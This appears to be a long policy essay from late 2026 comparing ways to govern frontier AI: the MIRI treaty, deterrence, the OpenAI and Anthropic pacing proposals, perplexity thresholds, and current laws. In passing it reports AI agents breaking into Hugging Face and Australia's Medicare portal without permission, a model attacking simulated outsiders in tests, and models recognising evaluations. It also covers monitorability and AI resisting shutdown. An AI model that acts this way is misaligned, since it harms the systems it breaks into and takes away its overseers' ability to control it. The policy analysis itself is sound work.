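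According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the idea depends on clear limits that others can monitor, and on the ability and the will to sabotage the project. Security also has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the system but weak enough for a rival government to get in. Developers are unlikely to keep it at that level on purpose, and the break-ins of 2026 gave them good reasons to strengthen it.

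AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to track each other's progress than MAIM's inventors acknowledge, because satellites can't detect a better algorithm the way they can a missile silo or a data centre. A country that underestimated its rival would act too late, and one that overestimated it might start an unnecessary war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. It predicts that deterrence will be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving, but says it might give safety research more time.

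*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends deterrence by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. That is plausible, but a country that fears a rival's lead could speed up its own project as easily as sabotage the rival's.

The treaty and deterrence overlap, since the treaty also ultimately relies on sabotage and force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that both aim to stop dangerous development by threatening to interfere with it. The treaty has a published limit, and inspectors can confirm that a country is below it, so its members are less likely to attack by mistake. Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring a signed agreement first.

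Neither approach offers a good way to deal with a nuclear power that refuses to stop. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre in Russia, China or the United States would risk a nuclear war. China and the United States are also the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

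### China and the lost benefits

Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say the Future of Life Institute's campaigns would slow innovation and let China get ahead, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. They have a strong case against a ban that applies only to the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

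A treaty would bind both countries at once, though the United States would still lose its lead. China would have to accept American inspectors, and both countries would have to believe that superintelligence threatens them more than the other country does. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government believed this in 2025. In November 2026 Trump and Xi left even their far more modest understanding on military AI unwritten. Taiwan is a further difficulty because it makes most of the chips but China doesn't recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement that already lets international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites.

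The ban would also prevent whatever good a superintelligence might do. Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep using today's models and build specialised ones, for example to discover drugs. These would provide many of the benefits of AI, but not the cures that Bostrom hopes a superintelligence would find. The ban might also last for decades, while the delays in Bostrom's basic model for people now alive are at most about nine years. Scher and colleagues reply that governments can end a long ban early if work on safety goes well, but may be unable to extend a short one in time.

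### Could the enforcer become the despot?

Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a powerful global enforcer in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been helpful or a mixture of good and bad, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, somebody would eventually blow up a city, and nobody could undo the discovery.

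Bostrom argued that such a discovery would almost certainly devastate civilisation as long as governments can't reliably stop individuals from acting, no world body can solve global problems, and people have widely differing motives. Protection might require extremely effective policing and global government. He imagined an extreme version of this policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers intervene when software detects something suspicious. But he didn't conclude that people should build such a system, and he warned that creating the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use them.

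While building a superintelligence takes thousands of chips, a ban would need much less surveillance than this, because inspectors could monitor buildings instead of people. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about 0.6 of a chip after three years to give the same protection. After five years it would be about 0.07 of a chip, which is less computing power than a good gaming computer has today. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's homes. Scher and colleagues say this would be wrong even if it were possible, and give it as a reason for restricting research, which would mean monitoring researchers instead of everyone.

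The investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times in 2025 that constant talk of existential risk could lead people to accept a totalitarian world government. His warning seems at odds with his having co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, but that doesn't make it wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that restricting who can build advanced AI concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

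Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company builds an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it, with few ways to stop them from making their power permanent. A ban would prevent that and give people time to design better institutions. This is a good argument against an unregulated race, but a weaker one against licensing and inspecting developers without stopping them, which might reduce both dangers.

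The treaty's two leaders are also rivals, which makes it less likely to produce a single world ruler. Each could veto the other, and each would keep its own army. Deadlock seems a more likely failure than tyranny at first. But the council could also grant exceptions to the training limit, so two governments that learned to cooperate could permit themselves what they forbid everyone else. Several of the enforcer's powers have limits in the draft that leave room for abuse:

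| Power | Possible abuse | Limit in the draft | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting suspected sites | Stealing secrets | 20 inspections a year per country; the inspected country helps choose the inspectors | The United States and China can block inspections |
| Interviewing researchers | Intimidating critics | The researcher's own country may observe | It may be the one doing the intimidating |
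| Switching off chips remotely | Putting pressure on a disobedient country's economy | Only when nobody can verify compliance | The council that gives the order also hears complaints |
| Sabotage and air strikes | Starting a war on a pretext | Last resort, with public reasons | The council reviews them afterwards, and an attacker with a veto could block a finding against itself |
| Changing the rules | Extending control indefinitely | Emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them | Other countries can only make recommendations |

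Governments could close some of these gaps. An independent court could hear complaints, with neither the United States nor China able to veto its rulings. Other countries could elect some members of the council. The restrictions could expire after a fixed period unless a large majority of countries renewed them, although cheats could then prepare for the expiry date. Bostrom suggested requiring several independent parties to consent before surveillance operates, and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. None of these limits would stop a government willing to ignore the treaty and strong enough to get away with it. The enforcer must therefore also obey the limits on training, because it would be very hard to overrule if it had its own superintelligence.

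The more likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, the more danger from a ban is worth accepting. Suppose a ban halves the chance that AI causes human extinction this century, but enforcing it adds a 1% chance of permanent world despotism, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. If the median AI specialist's estimate of a 3% chance of extinction is right, the ban removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, which is more than it adds. If the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is right, the ban removes only about 0.2 points and increases the total risk, unless it also lowers the chance of despotism through superintelligence by enough to make up the difference.

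## Should development continue only when set safety conditions are met?

Governments could license and inspect AI developers instead of stopping them, allowing companies to build stronger systems only while they met safety conditions. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each published a similar proposal. Critics replied that the conditions were too weak for the danger the companies describe, and that the companies would end up writing their own rules.

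### Two proposals on one day

Altman and Brockman describe two principles in OpenAI's proposal. First, developers would agree on limits to how much more capable than people a superintelligence may be, and would loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before taking a model past each capability threshold. The first principle would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because OpenAI thinks people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

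Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five parts. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes them roughly as follows:

1. Risk assessment: companies assess the dangers of training a frontier model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Testing and audit: government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
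3. Embedded evaluators: outside experts work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit: a company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.
5. Pacing: the authorities can block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities have passed certain limits while its safeguards lag behind.

The two plans differ most in how anyone would enforce them.

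| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's law |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | Developers by agreement, with society deciding how far AI should exceed people | Congress, plus any state that wants stricter rules |
| Who checks | Not specified | Agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |
| What happens on breach | Not specified | The authorities could block the model, and people harmed by it could still sue |

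OpenAI also doesn't say where the first limit should be, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This gap may be temporary, since a company can't reasonably fix a number for its rivals before it has seen their data. The lack of an enforcer is a bigger problem, because OpenAI's plan relies on competitors agreeing to hold back their products. That September, Amodei (2026) had warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some coordination of this kind would be legally difficult without government support.

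### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model does this on text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens,

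perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every actual next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely words. A model that gives half of them 1/2 and the other half 1/8 also scores 4. A perfect predictor would score 1.

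Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training. The scores below also draw on The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The middle column converts them into the typical (geometric average) probability that a model gives the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

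| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities expected, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A perplexity limit would therefore work as a tripwire. Developers would stop at an agreed score because new abilities are likely to appear beyond it, even if nobody can say what the danger is. By Pachocki's account, 0.70 would be an obvious candidate for the first limit.

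The limits on training compute in the MIRI treaty would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. A perplexity limit could stay fixed, because better algorithms also lower perplexity. But inspectors would need access to the model to check its perplexity, whereas they can count chips from outside.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. The first is that scores from different companies are hard to compare. Models divide text into tokens differently, and shorter tokens tend to be easier to predict. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a correction, which first multiplies the number of tokens by the logarithm of the perplexity to get the total error. Suppose model A splits a text into 1,200 tokens and has a perplexity of 3, while model B splits it into 1,500 and has a perplexity of 2.5. B looks better, but its total error is about 1,374 and A's is 1,318.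 Spreading B's error over A's 1,200 tokens raises B's perplexity to 3.14, which is worse than A's.

The problem with tokens can therefore be solved, but choosing the test text is harder. A company that trains its models mostly on code will do well on a test made of code. If the companies share one test text, somebody may train on it, and if each keeps its own, the scores aren't comparable. An independent body could hold a secret text and run the test, but that again raises the question of who should do the checking.

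Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements that developers make after the initial training. Letting a model reason at length before answering makes it much more capable without changing its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an OpenAI graph that shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted nearly all the progress between the two models.

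The other two weaknesses are that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about and that nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence. A lower score doesn't even guarantee more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. For example, a model that assigns probabilities of 95%, 95% and 45% to the right answers to three yes-or-no questions gets one wrong and has a perplexity of 1.35. A model that assigns 51% to each right answer gets all three right but has a worse perplexity, 1.96.

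OpenAI proposes using perplexity, alongside other measurements, to decide when a safety test is due. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity can't predict what an agent will do once it has access to other systems, and would instead test whether models respect limits on their permissions. That is a good reason not to use perplexity as the safety test itself, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't use it that way. The condition for passing the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

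*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) raises a deeper objection, arguing that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Equal steps on that scale can reflect unequal differences in hardness: diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, while corundum is one step above topaz and only about twice as hard. The objection barely affects OpenAI's thresholds, which need only a ranking. It is a bigger problem for the first principle, because limiting how far AI may exceed people requires measuring the distance between them, and no point on the perplexity scale marks human ability.

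### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's waiting period applies to recursive self-improvement. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, people could use the wait to study the new model before it helps build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend it.

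How much a 90-day wait slows development depends on how fast a company works. If each generation takes six months to build and nothing overlaps, the wait lengthens the cycle to about nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If AI researchers shortened the building time to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four months and cut the pace by three quarters. The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when people would most need it to.

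The speed limit would still allow rapid progress. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). By a rough calculation, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, and a 60-day wait allows six. If each generation doubled the length of task that AI can handle, that length could grow 16-fold or 64-fold in a year. At the recent rate of doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold. A company might also improve a model in small steps, none of which counts as "much stronger". The speed limit would therefore need to be backed by the fifth part of the law, the power to block a model.

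The wait would bind only American companies. Amodei says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if each delayed the next model by its full length. To slow China down as well, he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop people there from renting American data centres remotely, and protect models better against theft. This might preserve the lead, but it would also make it harder to get China to agree to limits of its own.

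### Who would check the companies?

Amodei's main answer to the problem of trust is to embed evaluators in AI companies. In September he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. An embedded evaluator might have objected when OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue in June, but could have changed the outcome only with the power to stop the test or tell someone outside the company.

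Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access. In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz praises the promise but says the companies have not fully kept it, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. In one case reported by Freedom Bunker, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had considered most informative.

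Mowshowitz also doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. The reports companies now publish are often revealing, sometimes embarrassingly so, but he thinks this is because their writers respect the spirit of the exercise. A law would need to give someone the authority to reject a bad report.

That authority worries Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, whom Freedom Bunker quotes. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down, and that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out. The second objection is weaker if the rules apply only to frontier models, which few newcomers can afford to train, though it still matters for a small company about to catch up.

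Anthropic's lobbying gives better grounds for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI called Amodei's essay very good in a post on X, but added that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, which would have done none of what the essay describes. According to Common Dreams, which quotes the post, that bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now opposes broad limits on state laws and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. As a fair test, Bullock suggests that somebody write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

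### What the companies have done without a law

Employees of AI companies called for restraint before the companies' leaders did. Constantin reports that in July 2026, 1,134 employees, including staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, backed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei adopted the phrase in September.

OpenAI has paused twice since then. In August it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another agent reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links that pause to the incident. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it didn't know whether other companies were keeping to comparable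 standards. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, whereas OpenAI's own proposal would have developers meet the conditions first.

Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says no incident prompted the delay. The company has also begun a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the current one.

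Sceptics see such announcements as business strategy. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days after the shares began trading. Scientific American noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a slowdown came days after the company had filed to go public. The motive doesn't determine whether the measures work, and a real six-week delay is useful even if the company profits from announcing it. But a company that adopts safety measures for commercial reasons may drop them when those reasons change.

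Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the best evidence for Amodei's own view that the public shouldn't rely on companies to regulate themselves. A voluntary pause puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when competition is closest, and a law that also bound its rivals would remove much of that disadvantage.

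### Are the conditions strong enough?

Amodei's plan seems too slow for the danger he describes. In September he worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. Until Congress acts, which may take years, his plan offers no protection beyond what companies choose to do.

He opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because of AI's benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included China. If he would, he disagrees with supporters of a treaty mostly about whether other countries would comply. If he would not, his position depends entirely on his belief that AI can be built safely, and Mowshowitz finds no argument for that belief in the essay.

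Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think judging models one at a time can't work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Pachocki's own forecast partly supports their view, since he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models become better at recognising tests.

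Existing tests can still catch some dangers, as AISI's did when Astra attacked simulated outsiders, and a regulator with the power to block a model could act on such results. But a model might pass every test while its evaluators doubt that the tests mean much, and a law would have to settle in advance what happens then. If the company may continue, Westover and Sheffield are right about the stamp of approval. If it must stop, the law would work much like the ban Amodei opposes, at least until somebody develops better tests.

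## What have governments done so far?

Amodei's proposed law would let the authorities block the training of a dangerous model. None of the main laws and agreements that governments had adopted by 4 December 2026 clearly gives anyone that power. Europe and some American states have binding rules, mostly about testing and disclosure, while the international agreements are voluntary. It also matters whether the rules limit which systems AI can reach, and whether they cover models a company uses only internally. OpenAI had not released the main model in the attack on Hugging Face.

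### Laws that bind developers

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest of these rules. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a level that the leading models almost certainly exceed. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers can show that they comply by following the official code of practice, which includes loss of control among the risks. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

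The EU's AI Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A company in California could therefore train a superintelligence and use it for its own research, and the European Commission could not stop it. If the company later sold the model in Europe, it would have to address risks from the model's development as well as its use, but by then the model might already have caused a catastrophe.

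The Act also comes closest to limiting AI's access to infrastructure. AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity counts as high-risk, and from December 2027 people must be able to oversee it and stop it. These rules apply to AI that a utility installs, so they do little about an agent that breaks into the utility's systems.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual sales above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of how they assess the risks from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Loss of control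 counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, but a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It broadly follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Both states set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, but New York raises it to $3 million after the first.

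For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of sales, and the EU's 3% fine equals about 11 days. The EU fine is large enough to make a company take care with its paperwork, but neither fine would deter a company that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, will keep setting the standard companies must meet, because the new Congress is unlikely to override them.

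### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes an accord that encourages companies to put internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, which according to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta means each company's own board. The accord doesn't require anyone to send the reports to a government. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that breaking the accord would have "consequences", but didn't specify any.

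A board may well act on an unfavorable report, since its members don't want to be sued. But it also answers to shareholders, who may lose money if a competitor releases a model first. The accord at least addresses training, which the EU's rules regulate only indirectly.

Its title doesn't mean that it is about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because the same day Trump ordered the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents. According to Görgen, the order defines the new term exactly as existing law defines the old one, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose another definition to Congress. For now, an American official who talks about super intelligence may mean ordinary AI software.

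### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held formal talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. The talks went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on interviews with four people who were there. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that China tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. That November the two countries agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

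The US and Chinese governments both changed their minds in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

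There appear to be no public reports of a separate session of the Dialogue, so whether that meeting took place depends on whether the leaders' own talks count. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said that a dialogue there would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI on 19 November. China's official summary promised more cooperation, but the two sides announced no breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

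Two days before the leaders met, public statements also didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). An opinion article, The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both sides knew then what a nuclear incident looked like, but nobody has agreed on what counts as an AI incident.

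In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that before setting up the channel, each government would need a system at home that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission.

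A case in Australia shows why companies need to report incidents to their own governments first. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A hotline between presidents would not have helped in the meantime, because the American government could not have passed on a warning it had not received.

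Even a modest channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a war. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese power station by accident, China would need to know quickly that the United States had not ordered the attack. The channel would be useful even if the two countries never agreed to limit AI.

### The call at the United Nations and the Delhi declaration

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly, a group led by Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to the Tribune, the first signatories included 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. The signatories want companies to publish safety protocols, backed by mandatory testing and outside review, and they want governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also want the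 UN to consider creating a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes a capability threshold.

The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign, so the signatories have little direct authority over the companies that matter most. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed such calls but thought they were not enough. In *Statement* (2026), he urged every country to license AI systems before development, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. The signatories could exclude companies in this way, and losing the whole of Europe would hurt an American company. But a company close to superintelligence might decide it could do without European customers for a while.

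The Delhi declaration of February 2026 has many more supporters but asks for less. Eighty-eight countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. According to Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026), the organisers extended the summit by a day because countries disagreed about the text, and won over the United States and others by making it explicitly voluntary and non-binding. The declaration promotes transparency, fairer access to AI, and human oversight of decisions in areas such as justice, health and credit. It also creates a shared collection of safety methods, which could help developers that want to be careful.

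| Commitment | Does it bind? | Does it cover internal use? | Does it limit access to infrastructure? | Can anyone stop a development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of sales | Only partly, and mainly once a model is on the EU market | Partly, for AI that helps run utilities, from December 2027 | No, but the Commission can take a model off the EU market |
| California's law | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million | Yes, through risk assessments | No | No |
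| New York's law, from January 2027 | Yes, with fines of up to $3 million | Broadly as in California | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | Yes, it recommends controls on training | No, but it recommends a team to prevent intrusions | No |
| US-China dialogue and channel | No published duties | Unclear, since "incident" has no agreed definition | No | No |
| UN call | No | Not singled out | No | No, but it suggests a body that could convene states |
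| Delhi declaration | No | Not singled out | No, though it seeks human oversight of important decisions | No |

### The reasons for restraint

Trump's main reasons for avoiding stricter rules are money and China. After Shenzhen he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). He also said "whoever wins SI wins". His administration opposes what he calls "globalist regulation", and The Tribune reports that he still calls the wider alarm a "hoax".

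Bessent told CNBC that attacks using AI come from Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American companies to stay ahead. Defenders do need good models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company, and Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help them investigate.

China's stated position is quite different. Xi said in September that both countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In the Tribune's view, Beijing is happy to talk about governance while "conceding nothing on capability". At home, China has had binding measures on generative AI in force since August 2023. They require security assessments of some services, but exempt organisations that develop or use models without offering them to the Chinese public. This leaves the same gap for internal use as in Europe.

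The two leading powers have therefore accepted very few limits on themselves, although they are willing to impose limits on each other. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries (The Straits Times). Such controls may slow a rival, but they don't make an American superintelligence any safer.

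Fear of losing to China is a weak reason to refuse a verified agreement that would bind both countries, such as the treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries' current relationship allows. He may be right, because each country still thinks it can win.

### The new Congress

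Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him.

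Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several bills that would fill gaps in the table:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced by a Republican and supported by members of both parties, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
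- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

The FRONTIER Act would be the biggest change with a realistic chance of passing, since it covers internal use and has support in both parties. Its weak point is the word "imminent", because a minister who waits for proof of imminent danger may get it too late. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill's requirements for incident reports and independent audits would help.

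The proposed ban's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Existing models can already do the first two to some extent, though they don't greatly exceed people at nearly everything. Depending on how the criteria combine, the ban could therefore cover systems far weaker than the word "superintelligence" suggests. That may be sensible if the aim is to stop development early, but legislators should make that choice deliberately.

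Democrats also disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law. But Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, says in the article that she is more hopeful than she was a year ago because voters care more and the states are passing laws. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

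### Asking a court to stop it

Four non-profits are seeking a halt through the courts without waiting for Congress. On 12 November, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

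The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. The non-profits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computers. They also cite a California law that stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

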